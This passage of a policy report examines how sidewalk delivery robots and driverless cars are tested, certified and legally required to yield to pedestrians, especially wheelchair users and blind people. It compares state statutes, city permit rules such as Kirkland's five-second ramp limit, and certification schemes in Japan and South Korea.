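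A city could borrow this method for sidewalk robots. The company would submit simulated results for hundreds of combinations of path width, walking speed and robot position, and an inspector would choose a few to stage on the day of the test. The company could not tune its robot to those few in advance, and the city would not have to stage every encounter.

Manufacturers can also earn points if their cars cope with variations of the test. The child may move at 3 or 8 km/h instead of 5, start closer to the car's path or cross at a different angle. The slower speed also makes the test relevant to older pedestrians, since 3 km/h (0.83 meters per second) is well below a typical walking pace. Faster pedestrians give the car less time to react. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes a variation in which an adult dummy starts four meters from the impact point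 and crosses at 8 km/h. Ignoring the time it takes to speed up, the dummy arrives after 1.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds at 5 km/h.

The pedestrian dummies represent an adult and a child, so the track tests do not include a wheelchair, walker or white cane. Manufacturers can get credit for recognizing pedestrians with a different shape or with accessories, but their evidence comes from ordinary driving, and the laboratory does not verify it on the track.

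None of the pedestrian tests matches the Santa Monica crash either. The hidden child comes from the near side of the road, while the girl came from the far side. The protocol has a far-side test, but its dummy is an adult in plain view. More importantly, the tester sets the car's speed, so the test measures how well a car reacts once a child appears, but not whether it would have slowed down beforehand. Koopman raised the same objection to Waymo's comparison.

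A tester could have a robotaxi drive itself along a mock school street with a line of stopped vehicles and record its speed at each gap between them, including the gaps where no child appears. A similar test for a sidewalk robot could use a hedge and a wheelchair on a motorized base traveling at 1.8 m/s. The base would not swerve or slow down, so the robot would have to make all the room.

### Narrow passages indoors

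ISO 18646-2 is more relevant to narrow sidewalks. It describes ways to measure how well mobile service robots detect and avoid obstacles and handle narrow passages, and how accurately they position themselves, follow a path and map their surroundings (ISO, 2024). The 2024 edition replaced one from 2019.

The standard covers only indoor environments, although an annex describes how to apply its tests outdoors. ISO also says the standard does not apply to verifying safety requirements, so a company should not present a good result as proof that its robot is safe.

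Navigating a narrow passage is also different from yielding in one. A robot that is better at fitting through gaps may be more likely to enter one that a wheelchair user needs. A tester could adapt the set-up to send a wheelchair toward the robot from the other end and check whether the robot waits outside. The tester should repeat this outdoors on a slope, in rain and in low sun, because a robot that keeps a straight line on a hospital floor may drift on wet leaves.

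How well robots avoid people in crowds needs its own measure. A trial at a stadium in Nagasaki set out to develop and validate one, according to the Japan Robot Association's *令和６年度成果報告書* (2025), a report on government-supported robot projects.

### Encounters with disabled participants

Tests with dummies cannot show whether a person understood what the robot was doing. Two of Han and colleagues' participants expected to hesitate at a gap between robots. If someone did, measuring the gap might show that it was wide enough, but timing the delay and briefly interviewing the person would show that it did not work for them.

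A staged test should include people who use power wheelchairs, manual wheelchairs, walkers, white canes and guide dogs, as well as deaf people and older people who use no aid. The tester first records each person's usual pace with no robot there. The robot then approaches them head-on, from behind, at a ramp and at a blind corner, in random order. Some runs should have no robot, because people who expect one every time will slow down in advance.

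The tester should tell participants to travel as they normally would, not to make room for the robot. The robot should run the same software as on the street, and its teleoperator should supervise the usual number of other robots. An operator waiting for one robot to get stuck will free it much faster than one watching several.

A person with a stop button can make staged encounters with volunteers reasonably safe at low speed. Tests in which someone suddenly runs into the machine's path should still use dummies, especially to represent children. Because volunteers know they are in a test, they may be calmer than a stranger who meets a robot on the way to work.

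### Recorded street encounters

Video from real streets records robots among strangers, in real weather and with operators under their ordinary workload. The video has to come from randomly chosen places and times to be representative, and its reviewers must not work for the robot company. They can then check the company's logs to see when a teleoperator stepped in.

Yielding is hard to test with recorded encounters because few involve disabled people. If one person in 200 on campus used a wheelchair, only about one of the 201 interactions recorded by Gehrke and colleagues would involve a wheelchair user.

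Street video also leaves out people who have stopped using the street. A wheelchair user who got stuck behind a robot may now take another route, which would make the robot's record look better. Counting wheelchair users before and after the robots arrive could reveal a large drop, but too few may pass any one corner for the comparison to be reliable.

### What Japan and South Korea check

In Japan, an industry body called the Robot Delivery Association certifies sidewalk robots. A company includes its certificate when it notifies the local authorities of its plans. The association outlined its safety standard in *遠隔操作型小型車 RDA安全基準等策定状況* (2023), and a summary from Japan's economy ministry (METI), *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, adds details about the stop button.

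| Test item | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A button that people can easily reach from the front and back, in a contrasting color |
| Crossing a road | Robot stops by itself before crossing and obeys signals |
| Collision avoidance | Safety function meets a defined level of reliability |
| Signal delay | Company states the longest delay it allows and what the robot does beyond it |
| Robots per operator | Company declares a maximum and justifies it |
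| Weather and roads | Company states the conditions in which the robot cannot travel |

For several of these pass marks, the company sets its own limit. This lets one standard cover very different robots, but the examination is then only as strict as the association's questions about those limits.

The outline has articles on collision avoidance and on how a robot communicates its presence and movements, but none on how long it may keep a person waiting. The stop button also doesn't help if the robot is already on a ramp. According to the Robot Delivery Association, a separate operating guideline calls for companies to show consideration for children, older people and disabled people, but the outline includes no measure of this.

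The association tests the robot at a test site and reviews the company's documents. Yokoyama (2023), in *遠隔操作型小型車の安全基準適合審査について*, explains that the certificate covers a type of robot together with its remote-control equipment. If the company changes where or how it uses the robot, the association must examine the difference. This rule makes sense for teleoperation because a robot that passed with one operator constantly monitoring four machines might do much worse without constant monitoring. The association is considering such a change (Robot Delivery Association, 2026).

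But Yokoyama also says that robots with the same parts and performance count as one type even if they differ in size. Size can determine whether a robot is able to yield. A robot 0.6 meters wide can pull over for a wheelchair user on a five-foot (1.52-meter) path, but a 0.7-meter version would leave only 0.82 meters, which is too little.

Nine companies had certificates by May 2026, up from four in February 2025. The Robot Delivery Association was about to start collecting information about accidents involving certified robots. Unless it also asks about blocked ramps, its data will miss them, as other collision counts do. The association represents Japan in work on IEC 63281-2-2, an international standard for delivery robots' safety requirements and test methods. In early 2025, it expected the standard to be published that year (Robot Delivery Association, 2025), but the draft was still approaching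 its final vote in May 2026.

South Korea requires a safety certificate before a robot may use the sidewalk. The scheme covers robots weighing up to 500 kg with top speeds up to 15 km/h, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baemin, Countdown to Deployment of Delivery Robots on Site*. It has 16 test items, including speed, stability, security and control devices. The same paper's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots* also lists emergency stopping, obstacle detection and crossing at crosswalks, and IoT World Today's *Mobile Sidewalk Robots Approved in South Korea* lists staying within permitted operating zones. None of these accounts mentions a limit on how long a robot may block someone.

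The South Korean scheme is useful because it can limit a robot to what it has shown it can do. In June 2026, Hyundai's MobED Pro received a certificate that bars it from crosswalks, because Hyundai had applied without the crosswalk test. Shin (2026), in *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets*, reports that the robot must also stay within its operator's line of sight and slow to 5.86 km/h or less on slopes.

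The same approach would work for narrow sidewalks. The MobED Pro is 0.75 meters wide, so on a five-foot (1.52-meter) path it would leave only 0.77 meters, too little for a wheelchair user to pass. A certificate could bar the robot from such paths until it passed a test showing that it stays out when someone is coming.

*A Study on the Development of Safety Requirements* (Ryu, Baeck and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why obstruction can drop out of such schemes. It describes a risk assessment led by the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, which now issues the certificates. Experts identified 26 hazards and rated each by how severe an injury would be, how often people would face it and whether they could avoid it. The 16 hazards with at least a medium risk led to safety requirements.

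One hazard was that a robot too large for a street narrowed by trees and bicycle lanes might block the way or hit something. The experts gave it the highest rating for frequency but the lowest for severity, so its overall risk was low and it led to no requirement. Ryu and colleagues also describe cases of robots obstructing wheelchair users as minor, citing the FreightWaves article about Emily Ackerman. But Ackerman was stuck in the road, so a rating based on injury should include injuries people could suffer while they wait, as well as those the robot could cause directly.

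Their paper recommends testing robots around children, older people, wheelchairs and strollers. That would be a good start if the tests measured delay as well as contact.

The workshop at MassRobotics called for baseline safety requirements that specify outcomes. A five-second limit on waiting would fit that description better than requiring a particular sensor, and it would apply equally to cheap and expensive robots.

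### How many clean encounters are enough?

Suppose a robot fails to yield in a proportion *p* of its encounters with wheelchair users, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

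Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is why 2,400 deliveries without an accident are still consistent with an accident rate of one in 800. The next table assumes that one encounter in 200 involves a wheelchair user.

| To show a failure rate below | Clean wheelchair encounters needed | Total street encounters |
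|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 million |

A single failure raises the number needed for the last row from 30,000 to about 47,000.

A large fleet could reach six million encounters. If a robot meets 30 people per delivery, that takes 200,000 deliveries, and Starship has made many times that number. But somebody has to check what happened in each encounter, and at ten seconds of video apiece, watching them all would take almost 16,700 hours. Software could pick out the wheelchair users, but if it has the same weaknesses as the robot's detector, it will tend to miss the people the robot failed to recognize.

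Waiting for street data also means that the company finds failures only after they have affected the public. If the robot fails once in every 100 wheelchair encounters, it will have blocked about 300 wheelchair users by the time it has encountered 30,000. A major software update could then change how the robot yields, and the company would have to start counting again.

Most of those encounters would also be easy, on wide sidewalks. If one in 20 happened at a ramp or on a narrow path, 30,000 wheelchair encounters would include just 1,500 hard ones. Even if the robot handled all of these correctly, its failure rate in hard encounters could still be as high as one in 500.

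A test site that staged 20 hard encounters an hour could complete 1,500 in 75 hours. It would find common failures much sooner. If a robot fails at one ramp encounter in 20, three hours of testing (60 encounters) would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

Recruiting more people provides more information than repeating encounters with the same people, because someone who travels unusually fast may cause the same failure every time. With 30 participants and 50 encounters each, even a weak correlation of 0.05 between one person's results means that the 1,500 encounters provide only as much information as about 435 independent ones. If there were no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would then be roughly one in 145 instead of one in 500.

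A test site will not reveal a fault that exists only at a particular corner, such as the mapping error that Starship blamed for the blocked ramp in Pittsburgh. A company should also stage an encounter at every ramp on its route before launch. At ten minutes per ramp, testing 200 ramps would take about 33 hours.

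## Does the law make robots give way, and may cities add rules?

A robot could fail every test of yielding and still operate legally if no statute or permit requires it to pass. In the United States, states write most of the rules on who gives way on a sidewalk, and their wording differs enough to change what a robot must do at a curb ramp.

### How state laws word the duty

| State | Duty toward people nearby | Status | What cities may do |
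|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Yield to or not obstruct their right-of-way; not unreasonably interfere with them | Pedestrian rules apply | Adopt regulations that robots must obey |
| Virginia | Not block public rights-of-way | A pedestrian's rights and responsibilities | Add safety rules for robots on roadways, but not ban them there |
| Missouri | Not block public rights-of-way | A pedestrian's responsibilities | Regulate operation, but not design, maintenance or type of cargo |
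| Pennsylvania | Yield to or safely navigate around pedestrians and cyclists | Legally a pedestrian | Ban robots where they would be a hazard, and little else |

"Right-of-way" has two meanings in these laws. In the Arizona Legislature's *Operation requirements*, it means a traveler's priority over others. In the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*, "public rights-of-way" are the streets and sidewalks. Missouri's statute, published by the legal research site Counsel Stack, uses the phrase the same way.

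A robot that drives up a ramp just ahead of a wheelchair user probably violates Arizona's rule, because it takes her priority. But it might not count as blocking the ramp under Virginia's or Missouri's rules, because it keeps moving and leaves the ramp free. A robot that breaks down on an empty ramp blocks it immediately, but it might not obstruct anyone's priority until somebody needs to get past.

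Virginia's statute does not expressly require robots to yield. When two people meet on a narrow sidewalk, the law generally lets them decide who steps aside. A robot with a pedestrian's rights therefore has roughly the same standing as a wheelchair user coming toward it, at least until it blocks the way. Missouri gives robots a pedestrian's responsibilities without mentioning rights, which makes it harder for a company to claim equal standing.

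Arizona also requires someone to monitor or control the robot to ensure that it does not unreasonably interfere with pedestrians. A company whose staff look at a robot only after an automatic alert might struggle to show that it complies.

D.C. Code's *Operation of a personal delivery device* gives a robot the same obligations and rights-of-way as a pedestrian, except that the robot must yield to traffic. US traffic codes usually count pedestrians as traffic, so robots in Washington, DC probably have to yield to them too. Arizona's law explicitly requires robots to yield to pedestrians.

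None of these provisions sets a maximum wait or a minimum clearance, although legislators set exact numbers for other requirements. Missouri's statute, for example, limits robots to 10 mph on sidewalks and requires lights visible from 500 feet. A February 2026 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) also omits wait and clearance limits. It would cap a robot's speed and weight but bar only "unreasonable" interference with pedestrians, so a court would have to decide whether 30 seconds on a ramp is unreasonable.

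### A pedestrian that must yield to pedestrians

Pennsylvania's vehicle code defines a pedestrian as a person on foot, a disabled person using a wheelchair or similar device, or a personal delivery device. The state transportation department (PennDOT) announced the change in *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021). A delivery robot may therefore use sidewalks and crosswalks, must obey pedestrian signals and needs no vehicle registration. Drivers must also yield to a robot in a crosswalk whenever they would have to yield to a person there.

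On the sidewalk, robots lose most of that priority. Section 8516 of the code, published by Counsel Stack, makes operators "yield the right-of-way, or safely navigate around, to all pedestrians and pedalcyclists." But another section, on the Pennsylvania General Assembly's website, requires a cyclist on a sidewalk to yield to any pedestrian. Read literally, the code counts a robot as a pedestrian, so a robot and a cyclist must yield to each other, and so must two robots. A judge would probably conclude that the legislature meant people to go first, but a robot has to be programmed with a definite rule before it meets a cyclist.

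Blind people also lose some protection when the law treats robots as pedestrians. A cyclist must give an audible signal before overtaking a pedestrian on the sidewalk, but section 8516 does not require a robot to do so. The state's white cane law makes drivers of vehicles yield to blind pedestrians, but PennDOT does not consider a robot a vehicle. A blind pedestrian therefore has to rely on the general duty to yield, which a robot can meet by silently steering around them.

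PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device* states that robots have the same rights as pedestrians. This makes sense only for traffic priority, and ISO's comparison with a bicycle shows why. A cyclist may have priority at a junction, but a driver who ignores it wrongs the cyclist, not the bicycle. People have social rights, such as the right to use a public street or protest on it, because they have interests of their own. An empty delivery robot has no such interests, although its owner and the customer do.

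Assigning duties raises a similar problem. Pennsylvania places them on the authorized company and its operators, whereas the Arizona, Virginia and Missouri statutes mostly address the device. A device cannot pay a fine or answer to a police officer. Moritz's *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene* describes a Dot robot that rolled into an Arizona police operation and did not respond to officers' repeated commands to leave. A DoorDash technician eventually took it away in a truck.

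### Pennsylvania's limits on robots and on cities

Pennsylvania legalized delivery robots in November 2020 with Act 106. According to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots*, the law passed mainly with Republican votes and took effect without the governor's signature. Accessibility advocates, pedestrian groups and labor unions made up much of the opposition to such bills.

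The act allows robots to weigh up to 550 pounds, not counting cargo, and to travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas and 25 mph on roads. An empty 550-pound robot going 12 mph has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, more than 40 times as much as the typical delivery robot discussed earlier. It would also be going much faster than the robot in any of the crash-dummy tests. Avride's Philadelphia robots are far lighter and slower, so their safety record will be weak evidence of how safe the heavier, faster robots permitted by the act are.

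PennDOT gives the maximum robot width as 32 inches. On a five-foot sidewalk, a robot that wide leaves 28 inches even if it pulls over to the edge, so a wheelchair user cannot pass. With the usual 36 inches for the wheelchair, the sidewalk would have to be at least 68 inches wide.

Where practicable, operators must run their robots on the shoulder of a road rather than on the sidewalk. This could keep robots out of pedestrians' way in suburbs, but few downtown streets have a usable shoulder.

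Pennsylvania Statutes' *General prohibition* (2026) also requires a company to get state authorization. In the first phase, an operator must stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight. In the second, remote monitoring is enough. PennDOT's website describes the move to phase two as automatic after 180 days, but the statute calls for evidence of safe operation. PennDOT can let a company skip phase one if it certifies safe operation elsewhere, and can return a company to phase one after offering a hearing. Because an operator stays nearby, phase one is a weak test of whether the robot yields.

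Pennsylvania Statutes' *Powers of department* (2020) gives PennDOT "general and sole regulatory authority" over robots, apart from a few powers left to municipalities. Pennsylvania Statutes' *Local regulation* lets a city allow robots on roads with speed limits above 25 and up to 35 mph. A city may also ban them from a road or pedestrian area after consulting the company and finding that they would be a hazard there. It may not otherwise regulate how they operate. Companies must give a city 30 days' notice before they start operating there.

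This is preemption, and the legislature had considered a weaker form. An earlier version of the bill, Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Pennsylvania 2019 SB1199 Amended*, required robots to obey municipal codes and to "yield or clear the right-of-way" to all other traffic. A wheelchair user at the foot of a ramp needs the robot to clear the way. The final act replaced that duty with the option of navigating around her, which doesn't help her if the robot is already on the ramp.

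Philadelphia could still use the hazard power to close its narrowest sidewalks to robots. If a robot cannot leave room for a wheelchair, someone may have to go into the road, which is a hazard even if the robot never touches anyone. The city probably could not impose milder rules, such as requiring robots to clear a ramp within five seconds or make a sound when they stop, because those rules govern operation. It is less clear whether the city could close a sidewalk only at rush hour. Jefferson (2025), in *New Law Legalizes Robotic Deliveries in Pennsylvania*, notes that the courts have not yet analyzed how far the ban on local regulation reaches.

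In May 2026, Councilmember Jeffery Young proposed a $1,000 surcharge on each sidewalk robot delivery, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Later that month, the bill still had no hearing date, according to Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Broad Street Brief* (2026). A company would surely argue that the surcharge is a ban imposed without the hazard finding that the state requires. State Representative Ben Waxman suggested restricting robots in crowded pedestrian areas, which fits a power based on hazard much better. It would also let robots use wide sidewalks, where they cause less trouble.

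Preemption does not stop local police from enforcing state rules. Philadelphia officers could act against an operator whose robot fails to yield, but they would need to see the encounter or get a recording of it. In the city's best-known police response to a delivery robot so far, officers arrested a pedestrian.

### The arrest of Carolyn Marvin

Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired University of Pennsylvania communications professor, had spent months standing in front of delivery robots to protest the loss of couriers' jobs. On October 14, 2026, she blocked an Uber Eats robot on a Center City sidewalk. In PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026), she says she had been there "quite a long time" when police asked her to let the robot finish its delivery. She repeatedly refused, and they arrested her for disorderly conduct.

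Police said they had responded to a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot," according to Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026). They issued Marvin a violation notice. She used to teach a course on freedom of expression and says she takes care not to block the sidewalk for people.

In *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026), the professor told CNN, "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did." She plans to fight the charge on First Amendment grounds. No news outlet appears to have reported an outcome by early December 2026.

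The duty to yield applies to "all pedestrians," with no exception for people who block a robot on purpose, so the operator had to keep the robot from pushing past Marvin, whatever her motive. Whether she was entitled to stay is a separate question. A driver must stop for a protester in a crosswalk, but the police may still order the protester to leave. Her arrest does not show that the robot had priority over her.

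Blocking a robot could be an offense only under criminal law. The definition of a robot as a pedestrian is part of the vehicle code, so it does not make blocking a robot the same as blocking a person. Pennsylvania's disorderly conduct statute requires that someone intend, or recklessly risk, public inconvenience, annoyance or alarm. The person must also fight or threaten, make unreasonable noise, use obscenity, or create a hazardous or physically offensive condition with no legitimate purpose. Under that statute, only the last of these seems arguable, and a quiet protest that leaves room for other people does not fit it well.

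The First Amendment defense is less certain. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the US Supreme Court said that demonstrators have no right to cordon off a street and let through only people who agree to listen. A prosecutor could argue that Marvin's protest consisted of physically stopping a lawful delivery. Marvin could answer that she left the sidewalk open to everyone who might have listened.

The robot's software cannot detect why someone is standing in front of it, as in Haben Girma's encounter. Whatever the reason, the robot should leave the person room, go around if there is enough clearance, and otherwise turn back after a short wait. A robot following this rule would have given way to Marvin as fully as to anyone else, though the customer's lunch would have arrived late.

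If a protester keeps following the robot and blocking it, the company might reasonably ask the police for help, as it could if someone kept stopping a human courier. But officers should not treat standing in front of a robot as misconduct in itself, because some people cannot hear an order to step aside or have no room to do so.

### What driverless cars owe pedestrians

A driverless car is a vehicle, so the ordinary rules on stopping for pedestrians apply to it. Most US states require drivers to yield to someone crossing in a crosswalk without a signal. Minnesota's rule is unusually easy to check because the driver must stop and remain stopped until the pedestrian has passed the vehicle's lane. A car that creeps forward before a slow walker has passed its lane breaks that rule even if it never comes close to them, and its log would show the violation.

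Such laws often protect only a person who has started to cross. Someone who waits at the curb until the car has clearly stopped may get no priority, and older and blind pedestrians have good reason to wait.

People who cross outside a crosswalk usually have to yield to cars, but in California a driver must still take due care for them. So the girl in Santa Monica may not have had the right of way, but this does not settle whether the Waymo car was going too fast past a line of stopped vehicles.

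Every US state has some form of white cane law. Pennsylvania's requires drivers to yield to a blind pedestrian who has a visible white cane or a guide dog, and to take any necessary precautions, including stopping. Unlike the crosswalk rule, it applies wherever the person is crossing. A blind person without a cane or dog still has the ordinary rights of a pedestrian.

A human driver can comply by looking for the cane, but the Montreal parking-lot tests suggest that software doing the same would often fail. A company can comply more reliably by making its cars stop for everyone who is crossing or about to cross.

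### How far cities may regulate driverless cars

Philadelphia has even less power over driverless cars than over sidewalk robots. Under a 2022 state law, PennDOT regulates the cars and local governments have no direct say, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported as Waymo prepared to launch there. 6abc's *Concerns over driverless cars in Philadelphia* reports that the city's transportation office told a council hearing the same thing. Once the state certifies a company, it has to give the city only 10 days' notice, a PennDOT spokesperson told PhillyVoice, compared with 30 days for a 150-pound delivery robot.

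Texas has barred its cities and other local bodies from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. This helps explain why the Austin school district could only ask Waymo to stay off the road while children were boarding buses.

The Minneapolis City Council passed a rideshare ordinance that would have required a human monitor in each driverless vehicle, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. An attempt to override the veto failed 7–5 on October 15, 2026, the day after Marvin's arrest, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. An override needs nine votes on the 13-member council.

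A human monitor could tell a blind pedestrian that the car has stopped, or move it off a curb ramp. But people are poor at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Operators on board did not prevent the Toyota shuttle's collision at the Tokyo Paralympics either. A rule on how the car must behave would protect pedestrians more directly, and the company could decide whether it needed a monitor to comply.

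Companies have a good argument against letting cities set yielding rules, because a car may cross several city limits in one trip and software that followed a different rule in each city would be harder to test. The argument is much weaker for decisions about particular places, since city officials know which sidewalks are too narrow for a robot and a wheelchair to pass each other and where parents line up outside a school. States could set one standard for how machines yield and let cities decide where the machines may go.

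Even under preemption, cities generally keep some control over their streets. If state speed-limit rules allow it, Santa Monica could extend the 15-mph zone near the crash site past the usual line of waiting cars. The lower limit would apply to human drivers too, so it would not single out driverless cars.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

Since April 2023, a national rule in Japan has limited sidewalk robots to 6 km/h (3.7 mph) and a width of 70 cm. They follow pedestrian traffic rules but must give way whenever they would hinder a pedestrian. This applies to a robot in someone's path as well as one about to hit them, but the rule does not specify how quickly the robot must give way. At the same weight, a robot at Pennsylvania's 12-mph limit has about ten times the kinetic energy of one at Japan's limit.

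Robot operators in Japan notify the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, instead of seeking approval from each city. Driverless cars need a permit from the commission, which must hear from the mayors along the route before deciding. A mayor can therefore raise a problem outside a particular school.

The United Kingdom has no comparable national scheme for sidewalk robots. The Highway Act 1835 bans driving carriages on footways, which leaves the legal status of delivery robots uncertain. Starship has operated by agreement with local councils. A council can withdraw its cooperation if robots block people, but pedestrians in other towns may not have equivalent protection.

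Since 2022, Britain's Highway Code has advised drivers to give way to people waiting to cross at a junction, as well as those already crossing. This is not a strict legal duty, but it covers hesitant pedestrians, whom many US laws leave out.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles aimed at making driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." This is close to the standard Koopman wanted to apply to the Santa Monica crash, and it lets a regulator ask whether a car should have slowed down before a child appeared.

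The act also gives local authorities a power that Philadelphia lacks. A company needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority (Transport for London, in London) to get a permit for a taxi-like driverless service. An authority worried about cars stopping across curb ramps could raise the problem before the service starts.

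## What do city permits for sidewalk robots require?

Where state law allows it, a city can set exact limits that state legislators left out, such as how long a robot may stand in someone's way. San Francisco, Washington, DC, and Auburn, Washington, require robots to yield but do not explain what that involves. Kirkland, a suburb of Seattle, gives a robot five seconds to leave a curb ramp when someone is near. Los Angeles forbids robots to stand on curb ramps at all.

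### Which rules are in force

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) allows companies to use sidewalk robots only for testing, and only with a permit. It was first proposed as a ban, with up to six months in jail for each illegal trip. The city was still running the permit scheme in January 2025, when it revised San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025).

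The Los Angeles transportation department (LADOT) wrote its *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) for a program meant to last one year. The City of Los Angeles (2023) has since added a section to its code that requires companies to follow the department's rules and lets the department amend them, so the 2021 figures could change.

In Washington, DC, the statute sets the basic duties, and the District Department of Transportation (DDOT) can add conditions to each permit. A permit lasts one year, according to D.C. Council's *Permits for the operation of a personal delivery device*. An older section, D.C. Council's *Personal delivery device operation*, is not the current law. It set a 50-pound weight limit and gave companies 24 hours to remove a stopped robot, under a pilot that ended in 2018.

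Kirkland's *Regulation of Personal Delivery Devices* (2023) and Auburn's 2022 ordinance are ordinary municipal laws with no end date. Chicago's program is a pilot that the city council approved in 2022, and it will end after May 2027 unless the council acts.

### Could an inspector tell that a robot had failed to yield?

A yielding rule is enforceable only if an inspector at a street corner can tell from its wording whether a robot has broken it.

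| City | What the rule says | What an inspector could establish |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Robots "shall yield the right of way to pedestrians and bicycles" | An obvious failure |
| Washington, DC | Robots "must always yield the right-of-way to pedestrians" | An obvious failure |
| Auburn | "Failure to yield right-of-way to pedestrians" counts as endangering people | An obvious failure |
| Los Angeles | Robots must not impede "the regular flow of travel" or stand on curb ramps | Any stop on a ramp |
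| Kirkland | A robot near a person must move right, and "vacate the ADA ramp," within five seconds | Any delay of more than five seconds |

If the robot that blocked Emily Ackerman's ramp in Pittsburgh had done the same in Los Angeles, a few seconds of video would prove a violation, because LADOT prohibits "dwelling" on curb ramps and defines it as being inactive for any period up to an hour. In Kirkland, an inspector would have to time how long the robot blocked the ramp. In the other three cities, the company could argue, as Starship did, that she was able to get past the robot.

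General wording covers some failures that the exact rules miss. If a robot drives up a ramp just ahead of a wheelchair user and forces her to brake, it has not dwelled on the ramp and may well be gone within five seconds. San Francisco's clause would still apply, because the robot took her right of way. A city could use both, with a general duty to yield and a time limit to settle the most common disputes.

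The Auburn rule treats a failure to yield as dangerous in itself, so an inspector does not have to wait for an injury. The D.C. statute is also better drafted than Pennsylvania's, because a robot cannot count as one of the pedestrians it has to yield to. The statute requires robots to yield to "traffic," which includes pedestrians, and the D.C. Council defines a pedestrian as a person on foot or using a wheelchair.

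In Chicago, companies operate sidewalk robots under permits whose terms two city departments jointly manage. The departments have described some of those terms to reporters, but did not mention a requirement to yield. The companies told CBS News (*Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*) that their robots go no faster than 5 mph and slow down near pedestrians, but a robot that does both can still block a ramp.

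### How well does the five-second rule work?

Under the Kirkland rule, a robot within 25 feet (7.6 meters) of a person must sound a bell or give another signal, and it must move to the right side of the path within five seconds. If it is on a curb ramp, it must leave the ramp within five seconds.

The ramp limit is realistic. A robot moving at 1.4 m/s can clear a ramp and its landing in 2.7 seconds, as calculated earlier. A wheelchair user approaching at 1.2 m/s takes 6.4 seconds to cover 25 feet, so the robot should be gone before she arrives. If she approaches at 1.8 m/s, she takes 4.2 seconds and might have to wait for almost a second.

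The limit works less well when the robot and the person are both moving. A robot going 1.4 m/s and a person walking toward it at 1.2 m/s will meet 2.9 seconds after they come within 25 feet of each other. At Kirkland's top speed of 6 mph, they will meet in two seconds. The robot could stay in the middle of the sidewalk until the person had to jump aside, without exceeding the five-second limit. To give five seconds' warning, the rule would have to apply from about 43 feet at the lower speed and 64 feet at the higher one.

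The rule can also send the robot in the wrong direction. If a blind pedestrian is following the edge of the sidewalk on the robot's right, moving right puts the robot in her path. The rule would also let a robot leave a ramp by rolling down into the crosswalk where a wheelchair user is waiting, or by stopping on the landing where she needs to turn. Kirkland could fix these problems by requiring the robot to leave 36 inches free along the person's route before they meet.

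Even so, Kirkland's rule comes closest to the five-part rule proposed earlier for narrow paths. It has a trigger, an action and a time limit, and the main missing part is a clearance.

### The other conditions

| Condition | San Francisco | Los Angeles | Washington, DC | Kirkland | Auburn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 3 per permit, 9 in all | 75 in each of 3 areas, with room to expand | 25 per company for the first 3 months | No cap, but up to 4 pilot areas | No cap, but 50 ft between robots |
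| Top speed on sidewalks | 3 mph | 5 mph | 10 mph | 6 mph | Not in city rule |
| Weight | No limit | 100 lb | Under 90 lb without cargo | Under 120 lb without cargo | Not in city rule |
| Sidewalk width | 6 ft, or room for disabled people to pass | Enough for accessibility rules | Not listed | 5 ft | 5 ft without the curb |
| Supervision | Operator within 30 ft | Trained remote operators, if used | Operator alerted to failures | Remote operator | Contact line staffed while robots are out |
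| Sound | Warning noise | None | Not listed | Bell or other signal within 25 ft | None |
| Lights | Headlights | Front and back, visible at 300 ft | Visible at 300 ft | Front, back and sides | None |
| Liability insurance | $1 million | $1 million, plus $1 million umbrella policy | Not listed | Amount the city accepts | Set by city engineering standards |
| Removal of a stuck robot | No time set | 2 hours after the city's notice | "Promptly" | 30 minutes | 1 hour if it blocks the way or is a hazard, otherwise 48 hours |
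| Reports to the city | Monthly, including violations and complaints | Collisions, theft and hacking | Injuries and property damage | Accidents and breakdowns | Video and logs after serious incidents |
| Penalties | Up to $1,000 a day, or loss of permit | Smaller fleet, or loss of permit | Not listed | $1,500 or more per removal by the city, or loss of permit | $200 fine |
| Disabled residents | General public hearing | Outreach plan and meetings | Field test | No consultation required | Yearly notice to state agency for blind people |

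The width rules are the easiest to enforce because an inspector can measure a sidewalk when no robot is there. A two-foot-wide robot stopped at the edge of a five-foot sidewalk leaves three feet, just enough for a wheelchair user to pass. Auburn excludes the curb from the five feet, but Kirkland does not specify whether it counts. Counting a six-inch curb would leave the wheelchair user only about 30 inches.

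Auburn's spacing rule addresses clustering like that of the Coco robots in Chicago in August 2026. That cluster would have violated a 50-foot rule even if someone could still squeeze through.

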